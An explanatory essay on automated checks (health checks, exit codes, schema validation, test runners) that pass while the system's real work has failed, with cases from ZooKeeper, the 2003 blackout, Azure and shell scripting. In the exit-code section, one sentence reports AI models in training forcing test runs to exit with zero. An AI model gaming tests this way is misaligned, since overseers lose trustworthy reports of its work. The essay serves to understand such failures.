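# Checks that pass while the system has stopped working: form, existence and exit-code checks as proxies for function

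## What does a passing check show?

Most software runs unattended, and its operators rely on automatic checks to learn whether it still works. A monitoring program confirms that a process is running, a scheduler records that a job ended without an error, and a validator confirms that a file has the right fields. These conditions are easy to observe and usually hold while the software is doing its work, but they can also hold after the work has stopped or gone wrong. Operators, and any programs that act on the result, then keep relying on a failed system. Familiar examples are backups that nobody can restore and web services that count as healthy while their customers get error pages. Developers now use the same kinds of check to accept or reject the work of AI agents and to score AI models in training.

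### An invented case

Suppose a company with forty shops has a scheduled program, or job, that runs at two each morning and writes a report of the previous day's sales. The report has one line per shop, with the date, the shop's number and its takings. At six another program reads the report and orders new stock.

Three checks cover the job. Shortly after two, a monitor searches the machine's list of running programs for the job's process. When the job ends, the scheduler records its exit code, a number the program returns to the operating system, which by convention is zero for success. A validator then compares the file with its schema, which defines the fields the file must have and the kind of value each may hold. For example, takings must be a non-negative number.

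One afternoon an engineer moves the sales records to a new database and leaves the old one in place, empty. That night the job connects to the old database and finds no sales for any shop. The job writes 0.00 for any shop without sales, to allow for shops that close on a holiday, so it produces a file of forty lines, each showing 0.00. All three checks pass, because the process existed, the exit code was zero and the file fits its schema. At six the ordering program orders nothing, although the company had taken $212,000 the day before.

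A system's *target function* is the work it is meant to do, which for this job was recording what each shop had sold. The running process, the zero exit code and the well-formed file are *proxies*, which people observe in place of the target function because they are easier to observe.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of the field's standard vocabulary, makes the same distinction. It defines a system's function as what its makers intend it to do, and judges failure against that function even when the system meets its written specification. It adds that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that deciding whether it was a failure can take judgment. The sales report is an example, because the same forty zeros would be correct on a public holiday, when every shop is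 shut, so the file alone can't show whether the system failed.

### Four kinds of check

An *existence check* tests whether a process is running or answers a signal. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running and restarting programs across many machines, an open network port can be enough to pass, even if the program behind it closes the connection at once, according to *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*.

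A *completion check* tests whether a job ended and reported success, usually by exit code zero. The job can be trivial. In a Kubernetes tutorial, the command that checks whether a program is alive only reads a file named "healthy". As long as the file exists, the command returns zero and the program counts as alive.

A *form check* tests the shape of an output, as the schema validator does. It can only catch errors that violate the schema. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of web services that AI agents use as tools, found that every silent failure it observed (one with no crash, error or alert) occurred on a request that had already passed validation.

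A *function check* exercises the target function or examines its result, and compares the outcome with a known expectation. For the sales report, a program could add up the forty takings and compare the sum with the card company's total for the day. The check would fail if the takings summed to zero while the card company recorded a six-figure total, but it would pass on a public holiday, when both totals are zero.

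*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a real case in which Jeon made database dump files, which are copies used to rebuild databases, that passed several checks but would not load. The files existed, had a plausible size, opened with the expected statement and matched their recorded hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. However, quotation marks and line breaks were in the wrong form, and two data types that the tables needed were missing. Both faults surfaced within seconds of the first attempt to restore the files into an empty system.

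The same tool can perform different kinds of check, depending on what the system is supposed to do. Validating a sales report against a schema is a form check. If a program's whole job is to produce blank forms with the right fields, validating its output against a schema comes close to a function check.

A *health check* is an automatic, repeated test whose result determines whether a program gets traffic, is restarted or raises an alert. Any of the four kinds of check can serve as one. In *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks*, Nolan (2022) describes a range from a web address that always returns the success code to a resource-intensive computation that runs through the whole service.

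### Reading a pass as more than it is

A passing check shows that the tested condition held when the check ran. The three checks on the sales job were right about their conditions. The mistake comes afterward, when a person or a program treats those passes as proof that the report is good.

A pass is easier to misread when different checks share a name. The Office of the Public Guardian's *ADR-007 Healthcheck Definitions* (2023) records that teams at that British government agency used "health check" for different tests. In one service it might cover only whether the programs were running, in another the connection from the web page through to the database, and in a third the link to outside services. The agency worried that engineers who moved between teams would assume a pass covered what it had covered on their previous team. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of AI agents, lists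 what each status proves and what it does not. For instance, a database accepting connections does not prove that the program that indexes upstream events has caught up with them.

In Jeon's main case, "no violation observed" was likewise read as "no violation occurred". A release gate is a set of automatic checks that must pass before new software goes out. On one run, a data store that the checks needed had not started properly, so two checks for false detections never ran, and only six of eight consistency checks did. The gate counted violations only among the cases that had produced a result, found none and passed the build. Builds passed in this way for about two weeks. Jeon found no coding error in the ordinary sense, since the gate computed what its author had written it to compute.

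Jeon collected nine such cases and recorded, for each, the evidence someone had and what they claimed from it. In all nine, the claim was stronger than the evidence. One observer found the cases while looking for this pattern and did not count the systems where it was absent, so the cases don't show how common the error is.

### False passes and false alarms

A check can be wrong about the target function in two ways. It can pass although the function is broken, which is a *false pass*, or fail although the function works, which is a *false alarm*. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same two ways for a detecting mechanism to fail, and call the first an unsignaled failure.

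Will Larson writes in *Healthchecks at scale* that the typical health check for a web service is a few lines of code that return "OK" unless a certain marker file exists. If engineers release a version that fails on every customer request, the check still returns "OK", and the routing software keeps sending customers to it. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* describes servers that have lost their connection to the database and may return errors to customers, while the load balancer, which distributes requests among them, registers every one as healthy.

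A check can also fail while the system works. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this happened during the October 2025 outage, when the health-check system for load balancers put new machines into service before they had received their network settings. Checks failed although the load balancers and the servers behind them were sound, and automatic procedures took working capacity out of use. Engineers ended that part of the outage by turning off the automatic response.

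Loosening a check reduces false alarms but can make it miss more real failures. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year's work cut false alarms across the company's release checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. False alarms matter because engineers stop investigating a check that often fails for no reason. The paper also warns against tuning a check only to reduce false alarms, since one loose enough never to fail catches nothing. We therefore can't infer from a low rate of false alarms what the *false-pass rate* is, meaning the share of broken states in which the check passes.

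There is a structural reason to expect that rate to be well above zero. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) uses the word "oracle" for any person or program that decides whether software behaved correctly, and points out that most automated oracles can test only conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The checks on the sales report are an example. A good report normally requires that the process ran, the job ended properly and the file has the right fields, but all of these can be true on a night when the report contains forty zeros.

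### The arithmetic of a pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of a pass in numbers. Those used here are assumed. Let the sales report be broken on 2% of nights, and let a check pass on 99% of the nights when the report is right. If the check catches 60% of breakages, it passes on the other 40%, and the chance that the report is broken after a pass is

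(0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%.

The table sets this check beside one that catches only 10% of breakages, over 10,000 nights.

| | Catches 60% | Catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Report broken, check fails | 120 | 20 |
| Report broken, check passes (false pass) | 80 | 180 |
| Report right, check passes | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| Report right, check fails (false alarm) | 98 | 98 |
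| Chance of breakage after a pass | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Chance of breakage after a failure | 55% | 17% |

A pass is evidence that the function works only to the extent that the check would have failed if the function were broken. A pass from the better check lowers the chance of breakage from 2% to about 0.8%, while a pass from the weaker one lowers it only to about 1.8%, which is little use. The weaker check still looks more reliable on record because it passes on 98.8% of nights, compared with 97.8% for the better one. A check that caught 1% of breakages would pass equally often whether the report was right or broken, so a pass would leave the chance of breakage at 2%.

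The meaning of a pass also depends on how many programs were faulty to begin with. Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are fault-free, and a series of tests that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. All 200 fault-free programs will pass, but so will about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has about a 29% chance of being fault-free (200 in 690), not the 95% that the 5% figure might suggest.

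Tests can be faulty too, so a pass may not be evidence that the code works. *CVeDRL* (2026) studies AI models that verify code by testing it. It derives, for a simple model, that a passed test raises confidence in the code only if the test's reliability exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the average coverage, roughly the share of the code that the tests exercise. If average coverage is one half, a test must be right more than two-thirds of the time.

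Repeated passes don't necessarily add evidence. If the 10% check had a fresh, independent chance of catching a lasting fault each night, the fault would go undetected for fourteen nights only about 23% of the time. But the empty database passes the same three checks in the same way every night, so the fourteenth pass adds nothing to the first. Three checks with the same blind spot likewise give little more evidence than one.

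Operators seldom know the false-pass rate of their checks. They discover false alarms by investigating them, but a pass rarely prompts an investigation. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that serves large language models, distinguishes loud failures, which get fixed because monitoring catches them, from silent ones, which pass every standard health check and persist. Incident records therefore underrepresent silent failures, and an estimate of the false-pass rate based on those records will be too low. To measure the rate, operators have to find breakages without relying on the checks, or cause them on purpose.

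### Where certification failure begins and ends

A *certification failure* occurs when a check passes and people or machines rely on the pass, but the target function has stopped or is wrong. The reliance is often automatic. According to Nolan, a health check in a modern system determines which servers get requests, which addresses other programs can find, whether an alert goes out, and whether the release of a new version continues. In the sales example, the ordering program relies on the pass while everyone is asleep.

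If the company had run no checks and a manager had opened the file and believed it, the forty zeros would have been a plain bug. The distinction between a plain bug and a misleading pass is not completely sharp, because software can report a pass where no check exists. Kubernetes, for example, treats the result of a probe as a success if the program's owner hasn't set one up.

A false alarm falls outside the definition because the target function is working, however much damage the response to the alarm causes. Fraud, such as editing the log to show an exit code of zero, falls outside it because the recorded condition never held. In a certification failure the condition does hold, as it did when the sales job ended with zero. Securing the log against tampering would therefore have changed nothing that night. A comparison with the card company's total would have caught the fault, though someone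 would have had to build and maintain it. Nobody had set out to satisfy the checks at the expense of the report, so it is unclear whether Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, applies to such a case.

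## How can a process answer its health check after its work has stopped?

A server process usually divides its work among *threads*, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share the process's memory. Some threads take in requests, some write data to disk, and some clear out old files. Another thread often sends the *heartbeat*, a regular signal meant to show that the program is running. If the thread that writes to disk stops, the heartbeat thread can carry on because it doesn't depend on the other. They are kept separate because a heartbeat that had to wait behind slow requests would make a busy server seem to have stopped. As a result, the heartbeat shows only that the process exists and that one of its threads still runs.

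### A server that could not write

ZooKeeper stores small shared records for other programs, such as a list of the machines in a group. It runs on several machines: a leader, which processes all changes, and followers, which keep copies. The leader sends the followers regular pings, and if the pings stop, the followers choose a new leader.

This arrangement failed in an outage that Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, describe. An engineer on call learned that clients had been unable to write for more than ten minutes, although they could still read. ZooKeeper has a status query, "RUOK", and the server still answered it with "IMOK". The bug report, Apache ZooKeeper's *Network issues can cause cluster to hang due to near-deadlock*, explains how both could happen at once:

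1. The leader was sending a copy of its records over the network. For each record, a thread took a lock, which keeps other threads from changing the record, and then wrote the record to the connection.
2. The machine at the other end disappeared. Under Linux's default settings, a write to such a connection can hang for more than fifteen minutes, and the thread held the lock all that time.
3. A client asked to change the locked record. The thread that begins the processing of every change waited for the lock, and later changes queued behind it.
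4. A different thread went on sending pings. The followers kept receiving them, so they never chose a new leader.

The leader's logs held few clues, and the symptom soon came back after a restart. The engineer who reported the bug proposed copying the record while holding the lock, releasing the lock, and only then sending the copy. That removed one cause of blocking, but the pings still ran on their own thread, so any other blocked worker could have the same effect. Lou and colleagues later found such a case in a newer release, which sometimes hung, with requests to create records timing out while the administration tool showed the leader working. The developers had fixed the first flaw but overlooked a similar one in related code. Apache ZooKeeper's *Network issue while Learner is executing writePacket* describes another hang, this time in a follower, which testers provoked in a still later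 release by deliberately disrupting the network.

A worker can also die while its process keeps running. In the database Cassandra, a faulty disk once killed the thread that saves recent changes to disk. Unsaved changes piled up in memory until the process was spending much of its effort freeing space. A worker can also get stuck in a loop, busy but never finishing anything. Yarn, a program that assigns work to machines, kept sending a new application to a machine whose network address it could not look up, and would have retried forever. Even a check that looks for activity can pass in such a case.

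### Watchdog timers

Engineers who build small computers into machines have long used a hardware device called a *watchdog timer* to detect hangs. The software must keep resetting the timer's countdown. If the program hangs, the resets stop, the countdown runs out, and the timer restarts the computer.

A watchdog timer works only if its resets depend on the program's work. Koopman's *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* (2010) lists failing to use a watchdog as the first mistake and resetting it from a timer interrupt as the second. A timer interrupt is a short routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals, pausing its other work. Suppose the watchdog restarts the computer after 250 milliseconds without a reset, and the interrupt resets it every 200 milliseconds. The main program can then hang permanently without triggering a restart, because the interrupt keeps firing even when the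 main program is stuck. EmbeddedRelated's *Watchdog Timer Anti-patterns* adds that the interrupt may reset the timer, provided it doesn't do so unconditionally. For example, it could first confirm that the main loop has completed a pass since the last reset.

A computer that runs several tasks needs evidence from each of them. Koopman's *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) compares relying on one task's report to being a parent who has three teenagers out on different dates and hears from only one. The Zephyr Project's *Task Watchdog* describes how the Zephyr operating system gives each task its own channel and can use a hardware watchdog as a fallback if the supervising software fails. Separate channels let each working thread report for itself, but they don't detect a task that checks in on time and computes the wrong answer.

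Watchdog design became a point of dispute in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a crash that the plaintiffs blamed on unintended acceleration. Koopman and another software engineer, Michael Barr, testified for the plaintiffs. According to *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article on the trial, a timer interrupt alone was enough to satisfy the watchdog in Toyota's throttle control system. Barr testified that the death of a single task, known in court as "Task X", had more likely than not caused the acceleration (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). The task controlled the throttle and much else. On this theory, the timer interrupt could keep resetting the watchdog after the task had died.

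These are claims by one side's experts. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reports that in a separate federal case, Toyota had asked the court to strike Barr's report, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers were improperly introducing a new theory of the defect. A later review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) criticized the Task X testimony on technical grounds; its author disclosed that several car makers had since hired the author's company. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says that NASA had looked for a specific software defect behind the acceleration without finding one, that the plaintiffs' experts did find it, and that the jury accepted their case and awarded $1.5 million in compensation per victim. The verdict settled who was liable, but it is weaker evidence that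 a task actually died in that car.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The best-documented case of a process that ran without working comes from the electricity grid. On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit parts of the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

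The trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility that used GE's XA/21 system to collect and display measurements from the grid. One of the system's programs sounded an alarm and showed a signal on the screen when a line or generator went from an acceptable state to a problematic one. The staff used these alarms to decide where to look, because no operator can follow all the readings of a grid at once.

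The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. Soon afterward the alarm program stalled while processing an event. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports GE's explanation that two processes had written to the same data structure at once and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. The two writes had to fall within milliseconds of each other. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug and had to slow the system down to reproduce it. The bug had never appeared before in more than three million hours of operation at GE's customers.

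The rest of the XA/21 kept collecting correct data and sending them to neighboring organizations. The control room screens stayed on and no alarm sounded, so the operators assumed the grid was in order. But an alarm program is silent both when it has failed and when there is no problem to detect, and the system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program itself.

Unprocessed events then piled up, and at 14:41 the server hosting the alarm program failed. The system automatically moved all of that server's programs to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it arrived, and the backup failed thirteen minutes later. Switching to a backup helps when the machine is broken, but this fault was in the program's state, which was transferred with the program.

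Each failing server automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who began restarting the first one without telling the control room. They finished at 15:08. Startup diagnostics verified that the computer and all expected processes were running, and the staff concluded they had restored the system. The alarm process did exist, as the diagnostics reported, but it was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. FirstEnergy had no procedure for testing whether its monitoring tools worked after a repair, which the Task Force counts among the causes of the blackout.

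There were other signs of trouble. Some remote terminals had stopped working by 14:25. In the control room, the paper charts kept scrolling while the servers were down, but the pens drew flat lines at the last value received. Investigators found no indication that anyone noticed. An operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, though the investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. When a neighboring utility called at 14:32 about a line that had shut off and come back, FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for the event and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

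Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut off, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines. An operator first told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working at 15:42. They discussed a complete restart, but by then the operators thought the grid was too precarious to go without the system for an unknown length of time. At about 16:06, the failures began to cascade across the region.

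The alarm failure was one cause among several. The Task Force sorts the causes into four groups:

- FirstEnergy had not understood how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to a collapse in voltage.
- Its operators did not know the state of their own grid, largely because of the alarm failure.
- It had let trees grow into the space under its lines. The three lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they failed.
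- The organizations that oversaw the regional grid gave no effective help.

Reading too much into a check also played a part in the last group. The regional coordinator, MISO, had a program that computed the state of the whole grid every five minutes from partial measurements. Around midday it gave a bad result. An analyst switched off the automatic schedule to find the fault, fixed it, got a good result from a manual run at 13:00, and went to lunch without switching the schedule back on. The manual run did test the calculation, but the program's function was to repeat that calculation every five minutes, and for more than an hour and a half nobody noticed that it had stopped doing so. A second fault then kept the program from working properly until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

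GE denied that its software had caused the blackout. GE (2004) pointed out that the operators still had access to accurate information, and the Task Force agrees that the data stayed valid. Without alarms, however, operators would have had to search many separate displays repeatedly to find the trouble, and they had no reason to start while they believed the alarms were working. On that reading, not knowing about the failure did more harm than the failure alone would have done.

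### Gray failure

Both the ZooKeeper outage and the blackout involve a mismatch between what a detector measures and what a user needs. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) builds a general model of this mismatch from incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In the model, a *system* provides a service, and an *app* is any program or person that uses it. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a *reactor* acts on that information, for example by restarting a machine. A *gray failure* occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The paper calls this disagreement *differential observability*.

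| | The app finds the system healthy | The app finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer finds it healthy** | No failure, or a minor hidden one | Gray failure: users suffer and no repair starts |
| **The observer finds it unhealthy** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Open failure, such as a crash: repair starts |

In the ZooKeeper outage, the apps were the clients whose writes timed out. The followers were the observer, listening for pings. The reaction would have been to choose a new leader, but that did not happen.

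In one of the Azure incidents, some virtual machines, the simulated computers that a cloud company rents out, had severe network problems, for instance because of a faulty driver. A remote manager monitored their heartbeats, but the heartbeats didn't use the failing connection. Each virtual machine passed its heartbeat by a local call to a program on the physical computer beneath it, which forwarded the signal over its own working connection. In the case that the paper charts, network traffic fell sharply soon after the virtual machine had moved to a different computer, but the manager kept recording it as healthy. It recorded the machine as down only briefly, when the user rebooted it to try to fix the problem. In such cases, recovery began only after a customer complained. As in ZooKeeper, where the heartbeat came from a thread that was not blocked, the heartbeat didn't depend on the part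 that had failed.

Spare parts can make a gray failure worse. Large data centers connect their servers through several interchangeable core switches, and if one crashes, traffic goes around it. A switch that silently drops some of its traffic still looks healthy to its neighbors, so they keep using it. Now take a request that a front-end server must pass to *m* other servers, waiting for nearly all of them to answer. If there are *n* core switches and each message takes one at random, the probability that the request uses a particular switch at least once is

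1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*.

A request that consults twenty servers through four core switches has a 99.7% chance of crossing any given switch. One bad switch can therefore slow almost every request, and each added switch is one more that may go bad.

An observer that misses the fault can also trigger the wrong repair. In another Azure incident, a storage server was low on space, but a bug kept the program that assigned data to servers from detecting this, so the program kept sending it data until it crashed. After the reboot the server counted as healthy, received more data and crashed again. A detector eventually marked it as beyond repair and removed it, which put more load on the remaining servers and pushed some into the same cycle. As with FirstEnergy's backup server, the repair was meant for a broken machine, but the fault was elsewhere.

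Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They base this on their experience at Azure and give no count. They also doubt that operators can close the gap completely, because a cloud company can't follow how every customer uses its service, and frequent probing adds load to a system that may already be struggling.

The definition is also limited because it requires some user to notice the problem. For most of the 88 minutes between the last alarm and the operator's report, the people who relied on FirstEnergy's alarm program saw nothing wrong with it, and after 15:08 the diagnostics found nothing wrong either. In the model's table, such a period falls in the top left cell, as a minor hidden failure at most, although the target function had stopped completely. A certification failure can therefore be worse than a gray failure, because no user knows there is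 a problem to report.

### What two surveys of failures found

Cases like these don't show what is typical, so the 2020 study by Lou and colleagues examined 100 *partial failures*, in which a process keeps running while one of its functions breaks, stops or becomes extremely slow. The researchers took bug reports marked critical from the public records of five open-source systems: ZooKeeper, Cassandra, the file system HDFS, the Apache web server and Mesos, which manages clusters of machines. They removed reports that came from testing, sampled at random from the rest, and discarded complete failures such as crashes, leaving 20 cases per system.

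In 48 of the 100 cases, some function was stuck, and typically the heartbeat still responded on time. In 17, an operation became so slow that it was barely usable. In 13, a module became a "zombie", meaning it had left its normal loop or continued after an error it could not handle. Fifteen failures were silent, with results such as lost data or wrong answers. Seventy-one of the 100 were triggered only by a particular condition, such as an unusual input or a fault in another process, which makes them hard to catch before release. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours, partly because the symptoms were misleading.

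The sample cannot show how common partial failures are, because the researchers excluded complete failures. It weights five systems equally, however often each fails, and includes only failures that somebody noticed, reported and rated as critical. With 100 cases, chance alone could also shift a figure such as the 48% by about ten points in either direction.

The same study reproduced 22 partial failures in six systems and reports that the built-in heartbeats "cannot handle partial failures at all". That amounts to a false-pass rate of 100% for failures that leave the process alive. The rate over all failures must be lower, because a crash would stop the heartbeat. Monitoring the replies that clients received missed 15 of the 22, because many of the faults affected internal work whose effects don't reach clients immediately. Checkers generated from each program's own code caught 20.

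Silent failures, in which a system breaks a guarantee about its behavior but keeps running and signals no error, are even harder for a health check to catch. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) describes such failures, including one that made an existence check give the wrong answer. A program can create a record in ZooKeeper that is supposed to disappear when the program disconnects, so that others can see which programs are alive. In this case, a program crashed but its record remained, and clients that looked it up kept trying to connect to the crashed program.

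The researchers drew 1,922 bug reports at random from nine systems and judged 747 to be potential failures in real use. Of these, 268 were silent failures of this kind. The share averaged 39% across the systems and ranged from 20% in the database MongoDB to 57% in the search engine Elasticsearch. MongoDB's developers leave many internal checks switched on in production, which stop the program when a condition it relies on is false. A silent failure then becomes a crash, which an existence check can catch. The researchers suggest that this helps to explain MongoDB's low share, though one system is weak evidence.

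The 39% is a share of reported and resolved bugs, and it could be too low or too high. Silent failures are usually undercounted, which makes the figure too low, but crashes that operators fixed with a restart and never reported may also be missing, which would make it too high. The researchers also kept sampling in systems where they had found few silent failures, and for closer study they chose 109 of the 268, preferring those with the fullest reports.

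In 73% of these 109 failures, the developers already had at least one test that covered the broken guarantee, and 68% of the failures broke guarantees that dated from the system's first stable release. The tests tended to check a guarantee in one setting, often that of an earlier bug, while the failure occurred in a different one. For example, HDFS once reported the wrong length for a file saved in an encrypted area. A test for that guarantee already existed, and it would have exposed the bug if it had included the line that sets up encryption in another test. In 40% of the cases, the system kept its guarantee at first and broke it later, so a check made when the operation finished would have correctly passed.

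The reports explain how users discovered the failure in 34 of the cases. Each time, they noticed an error in a different request or something odd in a log, a file or the speed of another task, rather than the failed function itself. Some Cassandra users discovered the failure during a data migration, when they saw markers for deleted data in a table from which they had never deleted anything. They canceled the migration in time and wrote that they had been "quite lucky".

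## Why does exit code zero not show that the job was done?

Operators usually check backups, nightly reports and other jobs that are supposed to finish, such as test runs, by looking at whether they ended with exit code zero. Such a job can return zero without having done its work, often because of a few ordinary lines of code.

### Who sets the code and who reads it

When a program ends, it passes a number from 0 to 255 to its parent, the program that started it. The parent may be a scheduler, a build system that compiles and tests new code, or a shell, which runs typed commands and scripts. Zero means success, and any other number means failure. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page in the Bash shell's manual, explains that this gives programs one way to report success and many ways to report different failures. For example, 127 means the shell could not find the command.

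A program usually sets its own exit code, so the code reflects whatever the program's author chose to count as success. Code running inside the program can also make it exit early with a zero, as AI models in training have done with test runs. The parent process usually learns nothing else about the work. The GNU C Library manual advises programmers to use the exit code only for "very broad information about success or failure".

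A shell script returns the code of the last command it ran, unless its author arranges otherwise. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems that The Open Group (2024) publishes, a script also carries on after an ordinary command fails. Take this backup script:

```
pg_dump sales > sales.sql
echo "backup finished"
```

The first line copies the "sales" database into a file, and the second prints a message. If the copy fails, the script still prints the message and returns zero because the printing succeeded.

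The line `set -e` at the top of a shell script makes the shell stop at the first command that fails. CloudBees, which provides a build service, turns this setting on by default and marks each build step as passed or failed according to its exit code.

### Codes that get lost on the way

Even with `set -e`, a failure can go unnoticed in a *pipeline*, a chain of commands in which each one's output becomes the next one's input:

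```
pg_dump sales | gzip > sales.sql.gz
```

Suppose a backup script pipes the output of `pg_dump` into `gzip`. If `pg_dump` can't reach the database, it returns an error and produces no output. `gzip` then compresses the empty input and returns zero. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, a pipeline returns the exit code of its last command by default, so the shell records a success. The pipeline also leaves a valid compressed file with nothing in it, which would satisfy a check that the backup file exists.

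The `pipefail` option makes a pipeline return zero only if every command in it did. Otherwise, the pipeline returns the exit code of the rightmost command that failed.

| | Code from `pg_dump` | Code from `gzip` | Pipeline by default | Pipeline with `pipefail` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the copy fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the compression fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

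Script authors have to turn the option on, and for a long time they couldn't rely on the shell supporting it. Schneider (2017), in *Get exit status of process that's piped to another*, tried it in the basic shell of the FreeBSD operating system, which rejected it as illegal. The Austin Group, which maintains POSIX, was discussing the option by 2013 but didn't add it to the standard until the 2024 edition.

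Build services add their own settings, which users may misjudge. In the forum thread *Future steps still running after previous ones failed*, a user of GitHub's build service asked why a build had continued after the step that installed a software library went wrong. The log showed that the service had started Bash with the equivalent of `set -e` but without `pipefail`. Once the user added `pipefail`, the service registered the failure.

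`pipefail` can also cause false alarms. The search tool `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching line. If a pipeline uses `grep` to find the errors in a log and a second command to count them, `pipefail` makes the pipeline fail whenever the log contains no errors.

Exit codes can also get lost outside pipelines. When a script starts a command in the background, the shell immediately records a zero for it, even if the command later fails. The parent process also receives only the last eight bits of an exit code. GNU's C manual therefore warns against returning the number of errors as the exit code, since a program that found 256 errors would report 0.

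### Programs that catch their own errors

Programmers often write code to catch errors, so that a small problem does not stop a large job. This Python fragment is typical:

```
try:
    upload(report)
except Exception as error:
    print("Warning: upload failed:", error)
```

If the upload fails, the program prints a warning, continues to its last line and returns zero. The warning appears in the log, but a scheduler that checks only the exit code will not detect the failure. Jeon studied a release gate that passed builds for two weeks without running all its checks. According to Jeon, the step that filled the gate's data store caught the error, printed a warning that infrastructure was unavailable, and continued. The only outward sign of trouble was that the gate finished in 48 seconds because much of its work never happened, and a short run time is easy to mistake for good performance.

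An AI agent can also return zero without finishing its job. Agents work in rounds, and developers usually limit the number of rounds to control cost. ConnectOnion's *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work*, an account by the developers of a tool for running agents, describes four agent jobs that ran in sequence overnight. The first, a task on LinkedIn, used up its rounds, printed "Task incomplete" and returned zero, so the scheduler started the other three jobs, which depended on the unfinished work. When an agent reaches the limit, the tool now saves the partial result and returns a nonzero code. It also records in a separate field why the run ended.

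This is one anecdote and doesn't show how often agents end this way. The repair also misses some failures. A run that the agent ends by itself still returns zero, with the reason "natural", even if the agent did the task badly or only in part.

### Jobs that find nothing to do

Sometimes every command works and no error occurs, but the job has no input. The following script loads each new sales file into a database:

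```
for file in $(find /data/incoming -name '*.csv'); do
    load_sales "$file"
done
```

POSIX specifies that a loop with no items returns zero. If the shops start delivering their files to a different folder, the script will load nothing every night and still report success. `set -e` and `pipefail` won't detect this, because no command has failed. The invented sales job that read an empty database went wrong in the same way.

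Returning zero is still the right default for a loop over an empty folder, since on many days there are no files to process. To tell those days from ones when files failed to arrive, the script needs information from outside the folder, such as the number of files expected.

### Tests that never ran

Finding nothing to do is more serious when the job is itself a check. The statement "every test passed" is true if there were no tests, just as every unicorn in an empty field is white. Logicians call such statements vacuously true. Debian's *pybuild-autopkgtest NO TESTS RAN should trigger a failure* (2025) includes a log with these lines, here without the ones between them:

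```
Ran 0 tests in 0.000s
NO TESTS RAN
pybuild-autopkgtest PASS
Job succeeded
```

Debian, an operating system assembled from thousands of separately developed packages, runs a package's tests when it builds the package. The *test runner*, the program that finds and runs the tests, has to be pointed to the right folder. In *Unittest*, a discussion among Python developers, a Debian contributor explains that if a package's tests move to another folder between versions, Debian can go from running all of them to running none. One participant's employer had built a guard against test files whose authors had forgotten the line that starts the tests. Another participant had been searching old versions of Python for the origin of a bug, and the search tool had counted as successes versions that were too old to contain the relevant test.

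The discussion led to a change in `unittest`, Python's built-in test runner. From Python 3.12, it returned exit code 5 instead of 0 when it ran no tests, as pytest, a popular alternative, does according to its *Exit codes*. Users then complained that files also failed when someone had deliberately skipped every test in them. The developers restricted exit code 5 to runs that found no tests. CPython's *unittest runner*, which records that correction, explains that the runner must have discovered any tests that were skipped. A run that skips every test therefore returns 0 again.

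| Test tool | Result when there are no tests to run |
|---|---|
| `unittest` before Python 3.12 | Success (code 0) |
| `unittest` now | Code 5 if it finds no tests, code 0 if it finds tests and skips them all |
| `pytest` | Code 5 |
| Gradle 8, a build system for Java and related languages | A warning if test files exist but no test runs |
| Gradle 9 | Failure if test files exist but no test runs; if it finds no test files, it skips the task without failing |

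The new Gradle rule in the last row does not catch every run in which no tests execute. In *Integration test task got no source after Gradle v9 upgrade*, a user reports that none of a project's integration tests ran after the upgrade, and that Gradle labeled the task "NO-SOURCE". The label means Gradle found no test files for the task, so the rule did not apply.

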